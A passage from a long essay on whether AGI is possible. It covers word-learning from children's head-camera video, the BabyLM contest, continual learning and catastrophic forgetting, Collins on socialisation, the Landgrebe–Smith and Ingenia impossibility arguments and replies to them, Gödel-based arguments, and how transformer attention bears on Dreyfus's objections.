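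Preschool tests would be a good guide to a machine's progress if it acquired abilities in roughly the order that children do. Language models haven't followed that order, since they could write passable essays on contract law while they still often failed Andon Labs' butter test. Preschool tests could badly misjudge a machine that develops so differently from a child.

### Learning words from one child's experience

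Other researchers have tried to give a neural network some of a real child's experience. Sullivan, Mei and colleagues (*SAYCam*, 2021) put head-mounted cameras on infants for about two hours a week, from the age of 6 months to 32 months. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one of these children and the accompanying speech. A small child is awake for about 4,000 hours a year, so the video covered less than six days of waking life.

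The training method is a version of *cross-situational learning*, the theory that children work out what a word means by noticing what is usually around when they hear it. One part of the system turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and another part does the same for an utterance. Training makes the two lists similar if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and dissimilar if they didn't. Leaving out a scaling factor, the system's probability that frame *i* belongs with utterance *i* is

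exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ),

where *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between frame *i* and utterance *j*. Suppose a frame shows a ball, and the candidates are "look at the ball" and "time for your nap". If the similarities are 2 and 0, the probability of the right match is e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88. Training adjusts the connections to push this number up. Over thousands of frames, "ball" ends up close to pictures of balls, because that is the only thing the "ball" frames have in common.

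The researchers then gave the system a word and four pictures, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The system chose the right picture about 62% of the time when the pictures came from the same child's videos, and about 35% when they were photos of objects on a white background.

This bears on Dreyfus's argument, taken from Wittgenstein, that a child can tell what "brown" refers to only if the child already shares some of the adult's interests. The network connected many words with the right things without sharing anyone's interests. But these were mostly names of common objects, which are the easiest words to learn this way, and words like "brown" and "promise" would be harder.

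The result from one child might have depended on which child was chosen, so Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with three children and about 500 hours of video. They trained a separate network for each child, and every network learned to match words with objects. A network trained on one child's videos could also recognise objects in another's.

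In *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) used much more video, 2,441 hours from 48 children. Their best system chose the right photo 81.6% of the time. However, it had learned to see from about 1.7 billion internet images, and learned only the words from the children's videos. Systems that also had to learn to see from those videos did far worse.

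The team also found that only about 10% of the utterances referred to something visible in the frame. They used another AI model to pick out those utterances, and when they trained the best system on them alone, its score rose to 88.8%. A child can often tell which remarks are about visible things, perhaps by following an adult's eyes or pointing finger, but the network had no such help before the other model selected the utterances.

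One-year-olds recognise few of the test words, although they have had more hours of experience than the networks. During their second year, their vocabulary grows much faster than any network's. So a machine can learn part of a child's vocabulary from a child's experience, but it doesn't yet learn as children do.

### A child's ration of words

The BabyLM contest addresses a similar question about grammar. By the age of five, a child has heard roughly 50 million words and handles grammar much like an adult. A language model trained on ten trillion words receives 200,000 times as many. Since 2023 the contest's organisers have therefore challenged researchers to train the best model they can on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category.

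The organisers supply text that entrants may use. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 29 million of the 100 million words in the 2025 collection were speech to or around children. Most of the rest came from children's stories, film subtitles, simple encyclopedia articles and conversations. That year the organisers also limited each model to about ten passes through its text. Earlier entrants had repeated it as often as they liked.

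The main grammar test consists of pairs such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here", and a model passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. People choose correctly about 90% of the time. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model it reviewed, an entry from 2024, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million.

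The models do much worse on rarer constructions that interest linguists. Turning "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question requires moving the second "is" to the front, which gives "Is the boy who is smiling happy?" Moving the first one gives "Is the boy who smiling is happy?", a mistake that children hardly ever make. Chomsky argued that children hear too few examples to learn this from experience, and so must be born with some knowledge of how grammar works. Models trained on child-sized collections of text scored little better than chance on forming such questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the contest has neither refuted Chomsky nor shown that he was right. Wilcox (2025), one of the organisers, emphasises that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from a human amount of text, but agrees that it doesn't yet do so in a humanlike way.

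Two identical networks, one trained on transcripts of talk with children and the other on Wikipedia, got the same score on the main grammar test, so speech addressed to children is not especially good teaching material, at least for these models. Having a teacher hasn't helped much so far either. In one category of the 2025 contest, a large model was allowed to respond to what a small one wrote. The winning system's teacher marked its stories for coherence, readability and creativity, but models trained on ordinary text without a teacher generally did better. Turing's point about rewards may be part of the reason, since a mark contains far less information than a page of text.

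In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a new category in the 2026 contest for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. Edman and Fraser's model, described in *Qwenfant* (2026), led that category when they submitted it, about 11 points ahead of the organisers' own model. Roughly nine of those points came from how they prepared the text. The largest gain came from joining short snippets into longer passages, and most of the rest came from having another language model shorten and translate text. That other model had been trained on far more text than any child hears, so Qwenfant's word count understates how much language its training depended on.

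In the 10-million-word category, a model developed by an AI system led the public leaderboard on 8 September 2026. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this system, Qiushi Engine, read the literature, designed training methods and ran the experiments itself. Its best model averaged 42.25 across nine measures, only 0.45 ahead of the best entry from anyone else. The top ten models scored between 67% and 73% on the main grammar test, but between 36% and 41% on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would give 37.5%.

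After four rounds of the contest, nobody has built a model that learns as much as a child does from the same number of words. Children's advantage may come from inborn structure, their bodies, the people around them or a better way of learning, and the contest can't show which. It also can't show that a machine needs a childhood, because developers can usually train it on more text instead. The gap matters most for skills that people have written little about.

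### Why models stop learning

Unlike a child, a language model stops learning once its weights are frozen, so if it has made the same mistake with a thousand users, it will generally make it with the next. *Continual learning*, the ability to keep learning from new experience without losing what one already knows, is one of the unsolved problems on Hassabis's list.

The main technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning something new disrupts what a network learned earlier. Suppose a tiny network computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and has learned, with both weights at 1, that the input (1, 1) should give 2. It must now learn that (1, 0) should give 3. It currently gives 1, and because the second input is zero, only a change to *w*₁ can correct this. Training raises *w*₁ to 3, which makes the new answer right but changes the answer for (1, 1) to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would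 get both right, and training on both examples together would find them. In a large model, billions of weights each contribute to many skills, and retraining on everything whenever something new comes up would take an enormous amount of computation.

Developers have other reasons for caution. They test a model before releasing it, and if it keeps changing, the test results no longer apply. Users may also teach it the wrong things. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist messages.

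Recent research has reduced forgetting without eliminating it. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and measured how much worse it became at answering older questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change every weight, but by only 11% when they added a large set of memory slots and changed just the few most relevant to each new fact. The same year Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study notes on passages and then train on those notes. Without seeing the passages again, it answered 47% of questions about them correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But when it studied many passages in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

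*Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (Norman, Lake and Ren, 2026) applied continual learning to the head-camera videos. Earlier networks had gone through a child's recordings hundreds of times in shuffled order, which no child does. The new system, BabyCL, goes through them once, in order, and stores past moments so that it can train on them alongside new ones. With the same amount of training, it did better than other systems that learn from a continuous stream, and came much closer than they did to matching a system that had access to all the recordings at once.

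### What memory tools add

In the meantime, developers have given models a memory outside the network. Software saves notes from earlier conversations, searches them when a new conversation begins, and adds to the model's input any that seem relevant. A coding agent that doesn't retain a project's conventions between sessions can keep them in a file and read it each time it starts.

This is useful, but it isn't the same as learning from experience. The judgement a salesperson develops over ten years, much of it tacit, is harder to record in notes than a customer's dislike of phone calls. The relevance problem also returns in a milder form, because a system with 50,000 notes has to find the three that matter now.

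A defender of memory tools could reply that notes can contain worked examples as well as rules, and language models are good at picking up a pattern from a few examples in their input. A model might therefore acquire some tacit skill without anyone changing its weights. But it loses the skill once the examples are no longer in its input, and has to pick it up again next time.

Developers can also use conversations with one version of a model to train the next. The learning then happens across versions rather than within any one of them, and it may take months. Human cultures accumulate knowledge in a similar way, although their individual members also learn.

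### Are language models more like people or libraries?

In 2025 the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans described large models in *Science* as *cultural and social technologies*, which let people use information that other people have accumulated. Writing, printing, libraries and markets also do this. A price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, but nobody thinks the market is a person or was brought up. The four argued that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents. On this view a language model gives people a new way to access their own culture, but hasn't taken in that culture as a child does.

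Gopnik had tested part of this idea in 2023 with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They argued that models are good at imitating what people have already done, while children also discover new things by exploring. In one problem, someone has to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. Most people associate the ruler with compasses, but the teapot is more useful because it has a round base to trace. Across problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85% of the time and adults about 96%. GPT-4 did so about 76% of the time, and the other models did worse.

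A nine-point gap between small children and a 2023 model doesn't look like a fundamental barrier. AI agents have since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and Qiushi Engine has found new training methods by running its own experiments, which is close to the kind of exploration Gopnik thought models lacked.

Farrell and colleagues are still right that these systems depend on an enormous inheritance from other people, but so does every mathematician. A system can pass on a culture and also add to it, so a language model could be both a cultural technology and an intelligent agent.

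### Collins on socialised machines

Harry Collins thinks that an intelligent machine would have to be a member of society. He had already argued that people can learn the language of a trade by talking to those who practise it. In *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018), he applied this idea to computers. A language belongs to a group, which keeps changing what its words mean and when it is acceptable to use them. Individuals keep up because they live among other speakers. Collins concluded that no computer would become fluent in a human language, or pass a demanding Turing test, unless it was fully part of ordinary human society. He also thought that gradual improvements to the methods of the time wouldn't make a computer part of that society.

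Collins wanted a harder test than a friendly chat. People constantly use their social knowledge to repair each other's faulty speech and writing without noticing. He therefore proposed testing whether a machine can edit as well as a competent member of the society can. An editor should normally change "definately" to "definitely", for instance, but not in the sentence "Tom wrote 'definately' on the board, and the teacher corrected him." A list of spellings is not enough, because the editor has to understand what the writer is trying to do.

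Language models now make corrections like this easily, so Collins's claim has done badly as a prediction of what computers could do without joining society. GPT-4.5 passed an easier Turing test than the one he wanted, and a long interrogation by skilled judges might still expose a machine, but he had expected that machines couldn't even become fluent.

In 2024 Collins revised his position, accepting that language models had improved startlingly and might be able to keep up with changes in human knowledge by learning from the internet. He still denied that this was socialisation. Sociologists distinguish *primary socialisation*, in which small children learn from their families how to behave and whom to trust, from *secondary socialisation*, in which older people enter a trade or profession. Collins argued that language models have had no primary socialisation, which is why they state made-up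 claims as fluently as facts. Their makers try to correct them afterwards by having people rate their answers and training the models to produce the kind people prefer.

One could reply that the training Collins describes is a form of socialisation. The model first absorbs how a society talks, and then members of that society approve of some of its behaviour and disapprove of the rest. This order is unusual, since families teach children not to lie long before the children have read widely. But it isn't clear why the order should matter if the resulting behaviour is the same. Collins's best evidence is that the behaviour often differs, because models still invent things. However, people with normal childhoods also lie and bluff, so a lack of primary socialisation can be only part of the explanation.

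### What taking part adds to reading

Collins's research on physicists gives a better example of something texts leave out. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had pioneered the search for gravitational waves, published a paper claiming new evidence for them. Collins found that physicists in the field had ignored it, and most hadn't read it, because they knew from talking to each other that the field had stopped believing Weber's results years earlier. Someone who had learned the subject only from journals would have taken the paper seriously, since it looked like any other.

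A language model can now avoid that mistake, because Collins wrote about it. But a group will always have reached some recent judgements that nobody has written down. Members of the group hear about these in conversation, while a system that only reads will learn about them late, if at all.

AI systems that work with people every day get some of this. An agent in a company's chat channels can read that a supplier is unreliable, be told that its report was too long, and save both facts in its notes. It does more than absorb old texts, since it acts, people respond, and it can adjust. But it still gets less than a new employee does, because it sees mostly what people type, and unless the developers retrain it, a year of work changes its notes but not its underlying abilities. Better continual learning would therefore make it easier for machines to take part in a culture and have something like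 a childhood.

Members of a group also answer for what they do. Qiushi Engine took part in BabyLM in the sense that it read other entrants' work and produced models that competed with theirs on a public leaderboard. But the paper carries the names of sixteen people at Zhejiang University, who would have lost their reputations if the results had been fraudulent. An AI system has little to lose in this way. Dreyfus would say that it therefore can't care about getting things right as a scientist does. That may be so, but the contest shows that a system can do competitive work in a field while people take responsibility for it.

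Language models have also begun to influence how people speak. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development studied recordings of hundreds of thousands of talks and podcasts, and found that after ChatGPT appeared, speakers made more use of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve". Collins had warned that language models might end up socialising people instead of the reverse. The effect is small, but it is hard to dismiss if, as Collins holds, a language is whatever its speakers keep making it, because some speakers are now picking up habits from a machine.

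## Is there a mathematical proof that AGI is impossible?

Collins wrongly expected that no computer would become fluent without joining a society. Later technology couldn't refute a mathematical proof in that way, provided the proof applied to real machines. Dreyfus never claimed to have such a proof, but some later critics of AI do.

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith make the broadest claim. They say AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, not just very difficult, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which Fjelland endorsed, came out in 2022 and has since had a new edition.

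### Complex systems and conversations

William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs their argument premise by premise. Rapaport is a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works. Slightly condensed, the argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
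2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can model complex systems that well.
4. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" in a special sense, contrasting it with a *logic system*, such as a program made of symbolic rules. A logic system follows strict rules, so a mathematician can predict its behaviour almost exactly. Engineers can't rely on predictions of how a complex system will behave. Complex systems are *non-ergodic*, which means that averaging their behaviour over time and space loses important information, and *non-Markovian*, which means that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith count fluid turbulence as one of the simplest complex systems and conversation as a much harder one.

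Landgrebe and Smith's example of how long to pause before answering, which Fjelland borrowed, illustrates both properties. Suppose the right pause is a fifth of a second in a heated argument and two seconds at a memorial dinner. The average, 1.1 seconds, is wrong on both occasions. The right pause may also depend on something a speaker said an hour earlier. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no set of recorded conversations could be an adequate training sample for a machine, because the next conversation will differ from all of them in ways that matter. They consider mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI, so on their view this limit would make AGI impossible.

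The example works against a machine that always uses the average pause, or one that keeps only the last remark in memory. But a language model bases each word on everything in its input, which can include the whole conversation and a description of the occasion. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could come close to collecting enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. Developers have since collected enough for models to do this in most of the conversations people have with them. The models still get some wrong, but people also often interrupt each other and misjudge silences.

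### What a proof of impossibility looks like

Landgrebe and Smith give the *halting problem* as an example of mathematical impossibility. Some programs eventually stop and others run forever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which is which in every case. Suppose someone had written a perfect tester. A programmer could then write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then runs forever if the tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if the tester predicts that it will run forever. The tester is wrong either way, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

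Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. He distinguishes two meanings of "cannot". The *epistemic* one is that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, and the *logical* one is that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith make the logical claim, but nearly all their evidence is for the epistemic one, since they argue that no existing kind of mathematics or AI project is good enough. They do consider whether mathematicians might invent something better, but answer that it would take a bigger advance than calculus and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

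He also finds that premise 3 is true almost by definition, because "complex" already means resistant to predictive modelling. The dispute is therefore about whether the brain is complex in this sense. Landgrebe and Smith cite a textbook for their definition, but that textbook takes the opposite view and describes complex systems as algorithmic.

Rapaport thinks they come closest to a proof when they remark that even an approximate model of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. Rapaport takes this as a claim about computing time, but it makes more sense as a claim about growing errors, as in weather forecasting. If an error of 0.001 degrees doubles every two days, it exceeds one degree after 20 days, so nobody can forecast the noon temperature on a particular day two months ahead. But a two-month simulation still produces realistic storms and warm spells, though not the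 ones that actually occur.

Realistic behaviour is enough for AGI. A model of Smith's brain might soon fail to predict what Smith will say next, yet still produce remarks as intelligent as his. Smith himself would have said different things if he had slept badly, and they would have been no less intelligent.

### Does a machine need an exact model of a brain?

Premise 1 is the weakest part of the argument. Rapaport distinguishes *emulating* a system, or going through the same steps, from *simulating* it, or getting the same results by any method. For example, two programs that sort the same list by different methods simulate each other without emulating each other. Most AI researchers only want to simulate intelligence, just as people can fly even though, as the computer scientist Edward Fredkin once said, they still don't understand feathers.

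An exact brain model would also have to copy a particular person's brain, since there is no generic one. People differ a great deal and all count as intelligent, so an AGI only has to perform within the human range.

Rapaport adds that leaving out detail may even be necessary for intelligence. Someone flying a hot-air balloon needs to know roughly how warm air behaves. Knowing the position of every atom in the balloon would hinder the pilot, who would never finish working out what to do. People get by with simplified models of the world all the time.

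Landgrebe and Smith sometimes hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. They say that a self-driving car needs reliability that only a mathematical proof can provide, and that no such proof is possible in real traffic. They may well be right about the proof, which is a good reason to distrust any company that guarantees its cars will never crash. But there is no proof that human drivers are reliable either. Rapaport thinks the relevant question is whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some of those accidents are of a kind that people never have.

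In 2024 he didn't think neural networks would be enough on their own. He wrote that ChatGPT only seemed to understand, and hoped that researchers would combine networks with symbolic programs for common sense. He isn't an enthusiast for the technology, but he still rejects the proof, and compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

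Only their doubt about whether brains can be copied survives. If nobody can model a brain accurately, Chalmers's plan to emulate one may fail, though he asked only for roughly the same patterns of behaviour.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a more precise argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation and that AGI is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that building it by learning from human behaviour is *intractable*, so it won't happen in practice.

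A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. At *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. If the time grows as 2ⁿ instead, a problem of the same size takes about 10³⁰ steps.

The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution *D*, which consists of situations paired with what people do in them. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* zeros and ones. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones that are appropriate, or humanlike, in situation *s*. Her task, which the team calls *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program no longer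 than some limit *K* for an algorithm *A* such that

Pr(*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ) ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that *A* does something appropriate. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance. The term ε(*n*) is a small margin that may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than one over some fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are eight possible behaviours, two of them appropriate, and the margin is 1/*n*. Choosing at random would then succeed 25% of the time, and for situations of 100 digits *A* has to be right only 26% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

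To prove that this is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues relate it to a problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone receives samples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and must work out which of two cases holds. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Telling them apart may be hard even though they are so different, because a short program that predicts every label may be extremely hard to find even when it exists.

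The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give the samples to her method.
3. Test the resulting program on new samples. Repeat all this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the perfect program must exist, because otherwise nothing could have done so well. If it doesn't, the perfect program almost certainly doesn't exist, because her method would have found something better than chance.
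5. So her method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so no such method exists.

### An assumption that nobody has proved

Step 5 relies on a proof by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, that learning programs of this kind is *NP-hard*. The question had been open for decades. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for all of them. Hirahara's version allows these methods to make random choices.

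This makes Perfect-vs-Chance intractable only if some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, even by methods that make random choices and are occasionally wrong. Computer scientists write this assumption as NP ⊄ BPP. It implies the more famous P ≠ NP. Most experts believe both, but nobody has proved either.

They also didn't seem close to a proof in mid-2026. According to a June post on the researchers' blog Computational Complexity (2026), nobody had a viable approach to P versus NP. Researchers couldn't even rule out an algorithm whose running time grows only as *n*² for SAT, a standard NP problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

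A related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, held that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The Ingenia theorem doesn't depend on this hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect it. But van Rooij and colleagues also say that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, and this doesn't follow from intractability alone. A method that takes 2^√*n* steps is too slow to count as tractable. At *n* = 10,000 it needs about 10³⁰ steps, but at *n* = 400 it needs only about a million, which a laptop can do in a moment. The theorem doesn't specify how large *n* has to be before learning becomes impractical.

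### Is human behaviour one of the hard cases?

The more serious objection comes from *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), by Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. The journal that had published the theorem later published this reply too. Guerzhoy noticed that *D* changes its meaning halfway through. At first it is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a fast program can generate. Dr. Ingenia's method might work well on human behaviour and fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case step 2 does not hold. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition.

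Guerzhoy shows that the proof is flawed by applying it to image recognition. If the situations are photos from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use for testing, and the behaviours are their labels, the proof implies that learning to label the photos is intractable. But neural networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof also implies that learning to tell dark pictures from light ones is intractable, when it is trivially easy.

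The proof does establish that no fast method can learn *every* such distribution, assuming NP ⊄ BPP. For example, if people answered each question yes or no by putting it through a cipher with a secret key, a computer with the key could generate such answers quickly, but no known method could learn to predict them without the key. Real answers depend instead on what the question means, just as chess players' moves depend on the rules of chess, so they have structure that a learner can look for. Some learning methods also suit some kinds of structure especially well, as the networks that succeeded on ImageNet suited natural images.

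Van Rooij and her co-authors could answer in two ways. They could say that their proof uses only distributions that a fast program can generate. Guerzhoy replies that these still include ciphers and many other things that nobody does. They could also say that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a cipher. But people usually write down the steps, and a learner who sees the steps has a much easier task. If someone hides both the steps and the key, nobody else can predict the result either, and failing to guess other people's secret keys doesn't indicate a lack of intelligence.

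Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable. A better theorem might one day show that it isn't, but that would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody knows how to write.

The performance of language models is also evidence that human behaviour isn't one of the hard cases, because the theorem's standard for success is low. If the theorem applied to people, no feasible method could learn to behave even slightly more appropriately than chance in complicated situations. Suppose there are a thousand possible replies to a long, difficult request and ten of them are appropriate. Chance is 1%, so a language model that replied sensibly only a tenth of the time would be far above it. Van Rooij and colleagues expect current models to look humanlike in casual tests and to fail rigorous ones. The models often do fail rigorous tests, but this shows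 only that they differ from people, not that they do no better than chance. The team could reply that even a long request is a small *n*, but then the theorem might be relevant only to situations more complicated than any that people deal with.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the oldest of these arguments in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed it in two books. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025) summarises their claim as being that people's mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program could list, leaves some truths unproved. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F could prove G, then F would have proved a false statement about arithmetic. So if F is consistent,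 it can't prove G, which makes G true. Lucas and Penrose argued that a mathematician can see this, while a machine that reasons according to F never can. Since this would hold for any F, they concluded that no such machine could be equivalent to a mathematician.

The standard reply is that the mathematician has seen only that G is true *if F is consistent*, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. This may be reasonable for a simple F, but a stronger machine can know it as well. An F that described all of the mathematician's reasoning would be enormously complicated, and nobody has shown that people could tell whether it was consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a system for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. Machines don't have to be infallible either. A language model can make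 an educated guess that a system is consistent, which is roughly what mathematicians do.

### Why wouldn't the same barrier stop brains?

Brains hold conversations, learn from examples and do mathematics. Anyone who argues that a machine can't do these things therefore has to identify a barrier that applies to machines but not to brains.

Landgrebe and Smith say that a computer needs a mathematical model of anything it computes, while a brain isn't a machine and doesn't need one. But nobody had to write a predictive model of conversation before training a language model, because the network learned from examples. Landgrebe and Smith deny that this is learning in the human sense, because the machine "merely computes algorithms taken from the theory of optimisation". Rapaport answers that human learning may turn out to be the computation of algorithms too.

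Van Rooij and colleagues can't appeal to a difference of this kind, since they allow that the brain computes. Guerzhoy (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that physical processes on Earth produced people who can talk. If producing such people is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. It is simpler to doubt that the task is intractable.

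Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution only had to produce creatures that survived, not match samples of existing human behaviour. That is a fair distinction, but it limits what their theorem could show about AGI. They define success as behaving as people do, and they apply the result to both human-like and human-level AI. A machine could be as capable as people without behaving like them. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, became better at go than any person without training on human games.

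Children are a closer comparison, because they do learn from the behaviour of people around them, and they need far fewer examples than a language model does. The obvious explanation is that evolution gave them a brain suited to this kind of learning. If so, the task is tractable for a learner with the right starting point, and van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that engineers can't find one.

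Penrose gives the most definite answer. He thinks the brain uses a physical process, probably a quantum one, that no digital computer can reproduce. That would explain why the limit applies only to computers, but it is a hypothesis about physics, and Gödel's theorem doesn't support it if the standard reply succeeds. Penrose would need to find such a process in the brain, or a kind of mathematics that people can do and computers can't. Such mathematics has become harder to find since AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

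## Do large language models refute Dreyfus?

Since no proof rules out AGI, Dreyfus's objections must be tested against what machines do. The most important test came after his death in April 2017. That June, researchers at Google described the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Its central procedure, called *attention*, handles much of what Dreyfus said rules could not.

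### How a model weighs context

A transformer represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. The list for "pen" starts out the same in every sentence, and attention then adjusts it to fit the words before it. To do this, the model uses weights it learned in training to compute three more lists for each word:

- a *query*, which determines what is relevant to the word;
- a *key*, which determines what the word is relevant to;
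- a *value*, which is what the word contributes where it is relevant.

Shakeri (2026), in *The Metaphysics We Train*, gives the usual formula:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all the words, and *d* is the length of a key.

Suppose a model reads a version of Bar-Hillel's playpen example, "The boy wanted his toy box. The box was in the pen." The model multiplies the query for "pen" by the key for each earlier word, number by number, and adds the products to get a score for that word. If the query is (1, 2) and the key for "toy" is (1, 1), the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by dividing e^score for each word by the sum of those values for all the words.

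The table shows this calculation for four of the words, as if they were the only ones. It uses invented numbers and omits the division by √*d*. For simplicity, each value is a single number, positive if the word suggests an enclosure and negative if it suggests something to write with.

| Earlier word | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toy | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.64 | +2 |
| box | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.24 | +0.5 |
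| boy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.09 | +1 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives about +1.5, which moves "pen" toward "playpen". Suppose the text is instead "The spy whispered that the box was in the pen." If "spy" has the same key as "toy" but a value of −2, and "whispered" has the same key as "boy" but a value of −1, the total is about −1.3, which moves "pen" toward the writing instrument.

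In a real model the lists contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have such clear meanings. The model also runs many versions of the procedure side by side, each with its own learned measure of relevance, and repeats this in each layer. One layer's result for "box" can therefore affect the next layer's result for "pen".

This avoids two difficulties that Dreyfus thought would defeat any program. The model learns in training which words could matter to "pen", so nobody has to list them in advance. There is also no regress of rules, because a transformer does the same arithmetic for every pair of words, whatever they mean. In the example, "spy" changes the reading of "pen" without any of the facts about size that Minsky wanted to supply.

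The model does check every earlier word, which Dreyfus thought people don't need to do. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs to compare each time, but computers do this very quickly. The model doesn't search through its background knowledge this way, because that knowledge is in the learned weights and not in a list. If a text mentions a sneezing racehorse, the model's calculations can make words about allergies more likely without first searching through irrelevant facts such as the jockey's birthday.

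Shakeri, who sides with Dreyfus on the larger question, accepts that attention can "zero in" on what is relevant without an endless series of rules. But attention is a matter of degree, and because the weights add up to 1, giving more weight to one word means giving less to others. A striking but irrelevant detail might therefore crowd out something important. The most important information is also sometimes missing from the text.

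### Pronouns and trick questions

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Levesque named these sentences Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, an AI researcher who later became a critic of AI and drew on Heidegger. Dreyfus's sentences about Mary, the dog and the window work in much the same way.

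Guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge gives a score of 50%. According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), no system beat that until 2018, when one scored 57.1%. A year later, a language model with extra training on such problems scored 90.1%, about as well as people. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), including Gary Marcus, a sceptic like Levesque, titled their history of the test *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

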